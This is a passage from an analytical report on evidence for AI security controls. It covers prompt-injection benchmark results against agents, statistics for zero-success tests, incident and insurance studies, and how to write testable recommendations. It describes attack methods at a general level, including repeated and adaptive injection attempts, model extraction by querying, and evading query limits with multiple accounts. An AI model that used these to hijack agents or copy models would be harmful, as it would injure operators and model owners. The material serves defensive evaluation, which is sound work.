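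AutoDojo also suggests that giving an agent clearer instructions, which takes almost no effort, could make attacks less likely to succeed. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the banking environment, adaptive attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the choice of action to the agent, but in 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. These were different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that clearer instructions would help. A researcher could test this by rewriting the same tasks with more and less detail.

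An attack's chance of success also depends on how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. The single-attempt rate is relevant to an operator whose agent reads one suspicious email a year, but it understates the risk if an attacker can send 200.

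Attackers usually succeed if they make enough attempts. NIST and its partners analysed a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model.

Other attacks are missing from benchmarks altogether. Kumar and colleagues compared InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases, with their registry of real cases involving agents. InjecAgent covers three of the registry's twelve types of entry point. All of its cases start with an attacker, so the benchmark can't measure whether a control prevents an agent's own mistakes.

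Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions or lie dormant in a model. The claim seems too broad for dormant attacks, since Chu also describes a benchmark for backdoors. But the finding does mean that there is no standard test for attacks that work through an agent's memory across sessions, which OWASP's voters ranked as the fourth threat.

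### What a score of zero means

When a control stops every attack in a test, the true success rate could still be above zero. Suppose each attack has a chance p of success and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3 / n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher than this, a run of n failures would happen less than 5% of the time. For AgentDojo's 629 cases, the upper bound is 3 / 629, or about 0.5%.

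| Trials without a success | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 27 | 11% |
| 42 | 7% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 330 | 0.9% |
| 629 | 0.5% |

The 629 cases are not independent, because they reuse the same 97 tasks and 27 attacker goals. If a filter recognises the wording of one goal, it will probably block that goal in every task. If the outcome depended only on the goal, there would be just 27 trials, and the upper bound would be 11%. The correct upper bound is probably between 11% and the figure for 629 independent cases.

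Researchers often run only part of the benchmark, which makes a result of zero successful attacks even weaker evidence. *SecInfer* (2025) used two attacker goals from the Slack environment, because the models it tested did poorly in the other environments. With Slack's 21 user tasks, that makes 42 cases, and zero successful attacks in 42 cases would be compatible with a true success rate of 7%.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports an attack success rate of zero that looks more certain than it is. The researchers trained a small Llama model in two ways and ran both versions on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. One version had an attack success rate of 0.91%, with an interval from 0.30% to 2.42%. The other had a rate of 0.00%, with no interval given. All the percentages fit a total of 330 cases, so the difference was probably three successes against none, which could easily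 be chance. By the rule of three, the true rate behind the zero could be as high as 0.9%. The interval may be missing because intervals are often calculated by resampling the results, and resampling a list of zeros gives only zeros.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic describes in a *System Card* (2026) dated 24 July, achieved a more impressive zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic lists these tests under robustness to adaptive attackers, so they are much better evidence than a fixed template would be. The upper bound on the success rate is still 2.3%. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor. Anthropic normally tests its models with safeguards switched on, so the zero doesn't separate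 the effect of training from that of the safeguards.

Testers learn more from adding scenarios than from repeating attacks on the same few, because some scenarios evidently resist almost every attempt while others fail quickly. In the February figures, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had independently had that chance, 98% of attacks would have succeeded within 20 attempts, but only 78.6% had succeeded after 200.

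The rule also covers only attacks like those in the test. If the fixed attack on PIGuard in *AutoDojo* had included all 629 cases, the upper bound on its success rate would have been 0.5%. The adaptive attacks succeeded at about 17 times that rate.

### What organisations did after failures

Records of real incidents are one place to look for controls that work, because they avoid the artificial conditions of a laboratory. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 news articles from three collections, AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract whatever each article reported about the response to the incident, and got usable results for 6,893 articles (71%).

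They then extended a classification of AI risk controls that MIT researchers had compiled from 13 published frameworks. They added nine subcategories to the original 23. The additions include court action, compensation, restrictions on a product's features, and denial. GPT-5-mini gave each article up to five of the resulting 32 labels, assigning 23,994 in total. Of these, 9,629 were for the new subcategories.

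About 40% of the labels describe responses that did not fit a classification built from frameworks, so the frameworks evidently leave out much of what organisations, courts and regulators do after a failure. Popchanovska and colleagues say the expanded classification increases coverage by 67%, but that figure is the number of new labels divided by the number of old ones. The number of subcategories grew by 39%.

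The study does not answer the question in its title. The researchers recorded neither what happened after each response nor what happened in similar cases without it, and they would need both to find out what works. For example, the model extracted from a report about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids that YouTube had apologised, removed more than 50 channels and tightened enforcement, but the data don't show whether children saw fewer such videos afterwards. The study also counts denying responsibility as a mitigation strategy, although Popchanovska and colleagues note that it serves to limit liability rather than to reduce harm. They rightly call their classification "primarily descriptive".

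The counts have limits even as a description. They count articles, so widely covered incidents weigh more. The authors reviewed 300 randomly chosen classifications and adjusted the prompts until they were satisfied. They report that different prompts changed each category's share by only 1 to 3%, but a model can make the same mistake with every prompt. Since most of AIID's incidents are not attacks, many of the responses have little to do with security.

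Researchers could use the same data to compare companies that withdrew or restricted the product after a first incident with those that only apologised or denied responsibility. They could count how many in each group had a similar incident within two years. Companies probably take stronger measures after worse failures, so the researchers would have to compare incidents of similar severity.

### Field studies of conventional controls

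Such comparisons exist for ordinary computer security. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 of them, eleven from industry and seven from universities. It includes only studies of real systems exposed to real attackers, with an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim or a ransomware infection.

The best-supported control was reducing the attack surface, which is everything an attacker can reach. This includes closing unused network ports and hardening systems (configuring them to offer attackers less). Quick patching had the next-strongest support. Both findings recurred across several studies with different data.

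Insurers contributed some of the best evidence because they know how many customers they have, which customers made a claim and often which controls those customers had. The insurance broker Marsh compared customers' answers to a questionnaire with their later claims. For each control, the table shows how many times as likely organisations without it were to make a claim as those with it.

| Control | Ratio |
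|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 |
| Management of privileged accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

In Marsh's data, organisations that used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, had only about 31% fewer claims, the smallest reduction of the eleven controls. This is surprising because Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of a compromised account by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations may apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's customers face more capable attackers. An attacker who can't get into an account may also find another way into the company.

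The same could happen with AI controls. A filter that blocks 99% of injections in a benchmark might reduce a company's incidents by much less if staff connect some agents without it or attackers switch to stealing API keys.

Other insurers linked claims to specific products. At-Bay reported a claims frequency of 0.19% for companies that ran their own Microsoft Exchange mail servers, 0.14% for users of Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for users of Google's. Coalition found that customers with software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim, and that one unfixed critical vulnerability made a claim 33% more likely.

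None of these studies was a randomised trial. Marsh tested one control at a time, without allowing for the others. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure from outside, such as open ports, so a control that is missing from the review may still work well. The review's two authors are affiliated with Coalition, whose claims report is among the 18 studies. However, the review favours maintenance that any competent IT team can do over products that a security company could sell, and it found no evidence for requiring any specific control.

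For AI systems, there seems to be no published study that compares incident rates between organisations that filter prompt injections, limit their agents or check their training data and similar organisations that don't. IBM's survey comes closest, but it includes only organisations that had a breach. Kumar and colleagues did not analyse whether controls worked because their sources seldom reported it. The findings on hardening and patching probably apply to AI servers, since attackers get into those through ordinary software flaws. The only evidence on controls for the model itself comes from laboratory tests.

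### How many organisations a study needs

Suppose 2% of organisations have an AI security incident each year, and a control would reduce this to 1%. For the usual 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, the number of organisations a study needs in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. With 0.02 and 0.01, this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. The researchers would expect 46 incidents in the group without the control and 23 in the group with it.

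| What the researchers compare | Rate without the control | Rate with it | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in one year | 2% | 1% | 2,300 organisations |
| Incidents in one year | 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 organisations |
| Incidents over two years | 4% | 2% | 1,140 organisations |
| Attempts that succeed | 20% | 10% | 200 attempts |

Precision depends mainly on the number of incidents, so following the same organisations for two years is about as good as following twice as many for one year. Modest effects are much harder to detect. A control that prevents a quarter of incidents might well be worth having, but a study would need more than 21,000 organisations in total to detect that effect. Detecting a difference as large as At-Bay's, between 0.19% and 0.07%, would take about 14,000 organisations in each group. A large insurer could run a study of that size, but very few university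 teams could.

The 200 attempts in the last row have to be reasonably independent, so 200 requests from one attacker's script would count as closer to one attempt than to 200.

### Organisations that adopt one control usually adopt others

A large sample doesn't remove confounding, which occurs when the groups being compared also differ in something else that affects the outcome. Suppose half of all organisations are careful and have a 1% chance of an incident each year, while the careless half have a 3% chance. If 80% of the careful organisations and 20% of the careless ones buy a filter that does nothing, the buyers' incident rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%, and everyone else's will be 2.6%. The useless filter will appear to prevent 46% of incidents, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

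Woods and Seymour report that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step doesn't help anyone recover encrypted files. Organisations that use it are probably better prepared in general, for instance with a tested recovery plan, which would explain the difference.

Confounding can also hide a benefit. Banks spend heavily on security and still suffer many attacks, because criminals want to rob them. A comparison that doesn't adjust for this could make good controls look harmful.

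AI incident records have the same problem. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, real harm occurred in 8% of the records for agents that needed a person's approval to act, and in 54% of those for fully autonomous agents. Approval may well help, but the difference mostly reflects how the cases came to light. Nearly all the records for agents with approval describe researchers' demonstrations and disclosures, which seldom involve harm. Only two describe attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, compared with 33 for fully autonomous agents.

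Researchers can reduce confounding by comparing organisations of similar size, industry and general security. In a study of web hosting companies that Woods and Seymour cite, size, measured by the number of addresses and domains a company managed, explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security measurements explained only another 3%. However, researchers can match organisations only on differences that somebody has recorded, and nobody has a good measure of how careful an organisation is.

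### Studies that could be done

Random assignment would remove confounding. Few companies would agree to go without a control for research, but many would accept a delay. In a staggered rollout, a provider of AI agents switches on a new limit for a randomly chosen quarter of its customers, then adds another quarter every three months until everyone has it. In each period, the provider compares customers who have the limit with those still waiting. Providers often release features in stages anyway, so the main extra work is to choose the order at random and publish the result. The provider could also measure the loss of usefulness by counting how many tasks customers complete.

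Two things could bias such a study. If the new control also improves logging, customers who have it will notice more attacks and may seem to be attacked more often, so the provider should search for incidents the same way for all customers. Attackers might also move from protected customers to those still waiting, which would make the control look more effective than it is. The provider could check for this by tracking whether incidents among waiting customers rise after each stage.

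In a case-control study, researchers take organisations that had an AI incident, find similar ones that didn't, and compare how many in each group had the control beforehand. This gives an odds ratio, which can't be calculated from IBM's data. The design also suits rare events because it needs fewer organisations. If half of the unaffected organisations have the control and it halves the odds of an incident, about 130 affected and 130 unaffected organisations are enough, compared with 4,600 for the study that follows organisations forward. Confounding remains a problem, so careful matching is essential.

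Insurers are well placed to run a prospective study of security controls. If they asked on the application form whether a customer's agents can send money or run code without approval, they would have the answer before any claim, so hindsight could not affect it.

Researchers can also run randomised trials on decoys, such as Langflow servers with and without a login. These trials need no volunteers, and because the decoys are otherwise identical, the results can't reflect differences in how carefully they are run. Researchers should assign each attacker to one version of the decoy where possible, and count attackers rather than requests. The results apply only to attackers who find and attack decoys, and these are probably less selective than someone targeting a particular bank. Decoys also have no real users, so researchers would still need a benchmark or a rollout to learn how much useful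 work the control prevents.

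## What a recommendation must state to be tested and carried out

None of these studies can begin until somebody decides exactly what to test. "Limit the number of queries to a model" is too vague for researchers to test or operators to carry out, because the limit could be ten queries a day or ten million. Some recommendations have only one of these problems. Operators can follow some advice exactly even though nobody can find out whether it works, and auditors can check the result of other advice that doesn't explain how to achieve it.

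### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley's *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) argues that a successful attack shows a system was insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because the attack that breaks it may not have happened yet. For example, Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't prove the password is safe.

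A claim that a control is necessary means that every system without it is insecure. To refute this, a critic would have to show that some system without the control is secure, which is impossible because nobody can observe that a system is secure. A claim that a control is sufficient is much easier to refute, because one successful attack on a system with the control is enough. Carlini and Wagner refuted the claims for distillation this way. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that researchers should refine all claims of security through counterexamples, but they cannot do this for claims of necessity.

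Weakening a claim doesn't necessarily make it testable. Changing "an attack will succeed" to "an attack could succeed" makes the claim true of any attack the control doesn't make impossible. In Herley's view, calling a control a "best practice" makes no claim at all. Even "this improves security" is hard to refute, because its supporters can explain away a trial that finds no difference. They can say that the control is a backup that matters only when the main defence fails, that attackers found another way in, or that there were too few attacks for a difference to show.

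Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which the control should make a visible difference:

outcome with the control, under the conditions > outcome without it, under the same conditions.

A recommendation's claim is false if its stated conditions hold and outcomes are about the same with and without the recommended measure. A trial with decoy emails can refute the claim that a certain permission limit at least halves the share of injected payment requests that succeed against agents that read outside email and can send money, whereas no trial can refute "agents need permission limits to be secure". The conditions must also be precise. If the claim is about a "sufficiently motivated attacker", its supporters can always reply that the attackers in the trial weren't motivated enough.

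The argument is strong against the word "must", but there can still be evidence about claims that use it. Fifteen years without an incident don't refute the prediction that somebody will eventually guess Herley's password, but they make it less likely that guessing attacks on that shop are common. Operators mostly need estimates like this rather than proof.

This does practical harm because lists of advice only get longer: a new attack can add a control, but no observation can remove one. Herley's example is the rule to use a different password for every account. A user with 100 accounts and strong random passwords would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as learning the first 1,362 digits of pi. Without measured effects, the advice also can't be ranked except by opinion, and Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about which advice to users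 was important.

### Advice that people can follow

In *Security Best Practices*, Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot (2022) distinguish an outcome, such as a strong password, from a practice, which is a specific means of reaching an outcome. They call advice actionable if it involves a known, unambiguous sequence of steps that its intended readers understand how to carry out. The same advice can therefore be actionable for a cryptographer but not for a shopkeeper.

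They applied this definition to 1,013 pieces of advice on the security of internet-connected devices such as door locks and cameras, taken from 69 documents by 49 organisations. For each item, one of the researchers answered a tree of yes/no questions, such as whether the wording was unambiguous and whether it described or implied any steps. Only 320 items (32%) were actionable. The British government had also condensed the advice into a code of 13 guidelines, of which only the ban on default passwords was actionable.

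In a follow-up, *A Close Look at a Systematic Method for Analyzing Sets of Security Advice* (2022), a second member of the team classified the same items and found 33% actionable. But the two raters agreed on only 80% of individual items, and random labelling in the same proportions would have produced about 56% agreement. The overall share seems fairly reliable, but the tree isn't reliable enough to settle whether a single item is actionable. It is more useful as a checklist for people who write advice.

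Actionable advice can still be bad. Barrera and colleagues give "encrypt stored passwords" as an example of vague advice and suggest fixing it by naming an algorithm. But security engineers normally hash passwords instead of encrypting them, because a thief who gets the encryption key can decrypt every password. Naming an encryption algorithm would make the wrong advice easier to follow.

Two of their other examples show how actionable advice differs from advice an auditor can check. One rule requires the removal of all personal data from a device when it changes owner. It gives no method, but an auditor can check whether the relevant memory contains only zeros. Another rule requires programmers to add at least 32 random bits, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. A programmer can easily do this, but an auditor who sees only the hash can't tell whether it happened. (In practice,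 systems usually store the salt next to the hash.)

Neither check shows whether the advice reduces successful attacks. A good recommendation should therefore include a way to test whether the control is in place and a prediction of its effect that a trial could refute.

### A template, with query limits as the example

The table below shows the advice to limit queries rewritten as a recommendation with nine fields. The example company sells access to a model that detects fraudulent payments. All the figures are invented.

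| Field | Limit on queries |
|---|---|
| Attack and attacker | A competitor with ordinary paid accounts copies the model by recording its answers |
| System | A fraud model that answers only "fraud" or "no fraud" |
| Action and parameters | Refuse queries from a customer after 20,000 in 30 days, counting all accounts with the same owner or payment details together |
| Responsible person | The manager of the team that runs the service |
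| Verification test | Once a month, send 20,001 queries through two linked test accounts and confirm that the service refuses the last one |
| Expected effect | The attacker's best copy agrees with the model in 78% of test cases instead of 93% |
| Cost | £2,000 a year, including lost sales |
| Evidence | The company's own extraction experiment; no field evidence |
| Review date | In 12 months, or sooner if the model's answers become more detailed |

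The company chooses the limit by attacking its own model. Its engineers build copies from more and more queries and measure how often each copy's output matches the original's on new cases. About half of the test cases should be frauds, because most real payments are legitimate, and a useless copy that never reports fraud would match the original on nearly all of a realistic sample.

| Queries used | Agreement of the best copy |
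|---|---|
| 0 (public data only) | 75% |
| 5,000 | 76% |
| 20,000 | 78% |
| 100,000 | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 93% |

The company can't interpret the other rows without the one for zero queries, which is easy to forget. A competitor could reach 75% without using the service, so 20,000 queries add only three percentage points. The company then checks how many queries honest customers make. If nearly all of them make fewer than 15,000 a month, the limit affects few of them. If many need 100,000, the company has to choose between protection and sales.

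The right limit also depends on what the model returns. Suppose that the fraud model is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with 100 input numbers, and that it returns the exact probability of fraud, p, instead of a yes or no. Then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + b,

where the x's are the inputs and the w's and b are the secret numbers that make up the model. The attacker knows the inputs and p, so every query yields one linear equation with 101 unknowns. With 101 well-chosen queries, the attacker can solve for all of them and get a practically perfect copy. No usable limit on queries would prevent this, but returning only a yes or no would make copying much harder. A framework therefore can't give one number that suits every model, but it could recommend the experiment.

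The period and the accounts that a limit covers also matter. A limit of 100 queries a minute allows 4.3 million queries in 30 days, so it may protect a server from overload without doing much against extraction. An attacker can get around a limit per account by opening many accounts. In the extraction campaigns that Anthropic alleged, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, far below a limit of 20,000. The recommendation in the table therefore counts linked accounts together, and its test uses two accounts. An attacker who hides the links could still get around the limit, so the claim covers only a competitor with ordinary accounts.

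### Four provisions from current frameworks

Two of the frameworks let the reader decide how often to do something. The UK code requires organisations to review and update the AI content of their security training regularly. Sotiropoulos explains in the implementation guide that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. A company that reviews its course once a year and one that reviews it daily could both claim to comply. The guide doesn't cover how to verify conformity, because standards bodies have a separate process for that. An organisation could make the provision testable by naming a training manager who compares the course with new ATLAS case studies every quarter and records the changes. It could test the effect by sending mock attacks to staff who have taken the new course and to staff who are still waiting for it.

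NIST (2026) has the same gap in an outline of security controls for predictive AI, such as models that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. The outline adapts NIST's general catalogue of controls, which leaves the frequency of vulnerability scanning blank. The AI version suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". The first two are useful, although somebody still has to define "significant". The third still leaves the organization to choose the frequency. None of the other ten controls in the outline has a suggested parameter. One of them mentions "uncontrolled queries" but sets no limit on them.

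In other ways the NIST outline comes closest to the template. Each control has fields for the stage of the model's life, the assumptions behind it and the attack it addresses. This partly answers Garraghan's complaint that frameworks often fail to match their advice to particular attacks. There are no fields for effect, cost, evidence or review date, but NIST could still add them, since it asked reviewers to comment on the structure. It planned to publish full drafts by the end of June 2026. On 20 October, the January outline was still the newest text listed on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. (The new name follows an executive order that tells US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".)

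ETSI's requirement that developers release cryptographic hashes for model components is easier to carry out. It specifies who is responsible and what they must do, and anyone can check whether the hashes exist. It still needs to specify the hash algorithm and where to publish the hashes. A developer who publishes a hash on the same server as the model complies with the requirement, but an attacker who replaces the model can replace the hash too, and the user's check will still pass. A developer could test for this by giving a colleague full control of a copy of the download server and asking them to swap the model without causing the user's check to fail.

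The 2025 edition of OWASP's list advises developers to require a person's approval before a model takes high-risk actions, but it doesn't set a threshold for "high-risk". For an agent that pays bills, the threshold could cover any payment over £500 and any payment to a new recipient. The developer could then mix fake malicious payments in with the real ones and count how many of the fake ones the approver rejects. The threshold also determines how much time the approver spends. If the agent asks for approval 50 times a day and each decision takes 20 seconds, that is about 61 hours over 220 working days. A lower threshold catches smaller thefts, but someone who has to approve hundreds of harmless payments may stop reading them.

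None of the four provisions states how much it should reduce successful attacks, what it costs or when somebody should reconsider it.

### A study that scored the gaps

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) is an attempt to measure such gaps. Five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI; and a data protection toolkit from Britain's regulator in that field, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). They recorded 136 "concerns", meaning passages that could weaken security if someone followed them as written, and rated each for probability and severity. Four industry experts reviewed some of the concerns.

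The study reports that NIST leaves 69% of the identified risks unaddressed and that 80% of the ICO toolkit's high-risk concerns remain unresolved. Both figures come from the paper's "compliance-security gap", defined as the number of concerns rated high or extremely high divided by the number of all concerns. This ratio doesn't measure whether anyone has addressed or resolved a concern. The published values also don't match the paper's counts.

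| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Recalculated gap | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |

The recalculated values are too close together to support any ranking of the three documents. The paper's discussion section gives another value for NIST, 56.41%, and one of its tables swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI.

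Two other scores have deeper problems. The "root cause vulnerability score" is the share of total risk that comes from each category of concern, and the paper compares the average of these shares. The shares add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of categories. NIST and the ICO have concerns in four categories and score 0.25, while ALTAI has concerns in only three and scores 0.33, which the paper interprets as worse. ALTAI would also have scored 0.25 if the experts hadn't rejected its only concern about an unenforceable control, so finding fewer problems made its score worse.

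The "attack vector potential index" is supposed to measure exposure to attack. Squaring each category's share of the concerns and adding the squares reproduces the published values: 0.29 for NIST, 0.30 for the ICO and 0.51 for ALTAI. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few companies dominate a market, and here it measures only how far a few categories dominate the list of concerns. A document with a single trivial concern would score 1, the worst possible value, while a document with a thousand serious concerns spread evenly over four categories would score 0.25.

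The underlying list is more useful than the scores. Of the 136 concerns, 60 are about processes without the necessary instructions and 33 are about ambiguous wording, such as "acceptable limits" with no definition. This fits what Barrera and colleagues found in advice on connected devices. But the list doesn't show that vague wording causes attacks. The paper illustrates its concerns about NIST's framework with the theft of data from the insurer Anthem in 2015 and a leak at Cloudflare in 2017, both of which happened before NIST published the framework in 2023.

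The researchers' change of mind about one recommendation also supports adding a verification field. They first judged the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer unenforceable, but after talking to the experts, they accepted that an organisation could make it enforceable by documenting each consultation.

### Whether detailed rules go out of date

Many people who write standards avoid numbers for good reasons. A limit of 20,000 queries suits one model and one method of extraction, and a better method could make it useless long before the next edition of the standard. Precise rules also tempt companies to do only what the rules require. The fraud company could enforce its limit perfectly and forget about an older interface that gives the same answers without a limit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for standards that are measurable and also stay close to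 changing threats, which is difficult to do in a single document.

A recommendation is best split across more than one document. Barrera and colleagues suggest keeping the advice fairly general and linking it to a separate source for the details, which its maintainers can update more often. For example, the principle that a customer's queries shouldn't be enough to build a good copy of a model could last for decades. A separate test procedure would name the best current extraction methods and change every year, and each operator would adjust its own limit to the test results. This would also make it harder to comply on paper without protecting the model, because an operator would pass only if the copy was bad, whatever settings it chose. The testers would have to try every interface, including older ones.

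Earlier advice on connected devices shows how the split can go wrong. *Systematic Analysis and Comparison of Security Advice as Datasets* (Bellman and van Oorschot, 2022) compared the British code of 13 guidelines with the ETSI standard that grew out of it, much as ETSI's AI requirements later grew out of the UK's AI code. The paper found the ETSI version clearer about how to carry out the advice. ETSI left fully testable requirements to other standards and has since published a document on how to confirm conformance. But for technical details, both the code and the standard referred readers to the collection of about 1,000 items without saying which ones to use, and many of the standard's other references were to whole documents or organisations. A split therefore works only if each principle links to a specific, dated test and somebody keeps that test up to date.

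A small operator, such as a bakery with a chatbot, can't run an extraction experiment, so a recommendation that requires one is no more useful to it than a vague principle. A fixed default from the model's provider is probably better for such operators, even if it is sometimes wrong.

### Deciding when the evidence is weak

An operator usually has to decide about a control before anyone has tested it properly. The formula from the first section becomes easier to use if we combine some of its terms. A control is worth its cost if

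yearly probability of a successful attack × loss × proportional reduction > yearly cost.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost £500,000, and that a control would reduce the expected loss by 30%. The control is then worth up to 0.02 × £500,000 × 0.3 = £3,000 a year.

All three inputs are uncertain, but usually to different degrees. An operator can often estimate the loss reasonably well from its own accounts, but its estimate of the probability of an attack may be wrong by a factor of ten. It makes sense to vary the least certain input first and see whether the decision changes.

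| Yearly probability of attack | Worth if the control cuts losses by 10% | By 30% | By 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | £100 | £300 | £600 |
| 2% | £1,000 | £3,000 | £6,000 |
| 10% | £5,000 | £15,000 | £30,000 |

If the operator is confident about the 30%, a control that costs £200 a year is worth having at any of these probabilities, and one that costs £20,000 is not worth having at any of them. More evidence about the probability matters only for controls that cost between £300 and £15,000. For those, the operator can calculate the break-even probability by multiplying the loss by the reduction and dividing the cost by the result. A control that costs £1,500 breaks even at 1%. People often find it easier to judge whether the probability of an attack is above 1% than to estimate the probability itself.

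For controls on the model itself, the reduction in loss may be the least certain number. A filter that cuts losses by 30% against known attacks may cut them by only 5% against adaptive attackers, which would lower its value from £3,000 to £500. Laboratory results also have to be converted into money. The query limit in the template costs £2,000 a year, so with the same probability and loss it has to reduce the expected loss by at least 20% to cover its cost. The experiment shows that the thief's copy would be worse, but the company still has to judge how many customers it would lose to that copy.

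The rule can mislead an operator that adds up the benefits of several controls. If two controls each prevent 30% of the losses independently, together they prevent 51%, not 60%. The second is worth only £2,100, or nothing if it stops exactly the same attacks as the first. The rule also treats a 2% chance of losing £500,000 as no worse than a certain loss of £10,000. A small company that the larger loss would bankrupt may reasonably pay more than the rule suggests, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

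The same arithmetic can put a value on better evidence. Suppose the operator considers it equally likely that the yearly probability is 0.5% or 6%, and the control costs £4,000 a year. The control is worth £750 in the first case and £9,000 in the second, or £4,875 on average, so the operator should buy it and expect to gain £875 a year. If the operator knew the true probability, it would buy the control only in the second case and gain £2,500 a year on average. Knowing the true probability is therefore worth £1,625 a year, which would hardly pay for a study. But if 10,000 operators are in the same position, it is worth about £16 million a year in total. This is a good argument for governments, insurers or large providers to pay for the research, because no single operator has enough reason to.

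### Acting before the evidence is complete

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which covers AI regulation in general and not only security, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In their view, the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find and study the risks. Requiring attack reports would serve this aim, and a government that waits for better evidence before requiring them may never get that evidence without the reports.

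The best counterargument, from Herley's work, is that poor advice uses up effort people could spend on something better. If a small company divides 200 hours a year of AI security work equally among the 72 items in the earlier version of ETSI's requirements, each item gets less than three hours. That may be enough to write a policy but not to put a login in front of every server, which has much stronger evidence behind it. Adding a speculative 73rd item takes time away from the login, even if the new item is harmless.

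The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because controls differ in how much effort a mistake would waste. Herley points out that waste is more tolerable when most of the effort is made once, at the start, as when engineers verify a cryptographic method, than when people have to keep making it. An operator can adopt a one-off control, such as removing an unused permission from an agent, on fairly weak evidence, but needs better evidence for a control that interrupts staff every day. Logging and incident reports also take continuing effort, but they are especially worth adopting early because they produce the evidence that later decisions need.

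A review date could keep the list of controls from growing indefinitely, but only if each control lapses on that date unless someone gives a reason to keep it. The reason shouldn't have to be a recent incident, because a year without incidents doesn't show that a control is unnecessary. The reviewer should instead repeat the attack the control is meant to stop on a test system without the control. If the attack no longer works because developers have fixed the underlying flaw, the operator can drop the control and spend the time elsewhere. If it still works, the operator can apply the cost rule to the new result and decide again.
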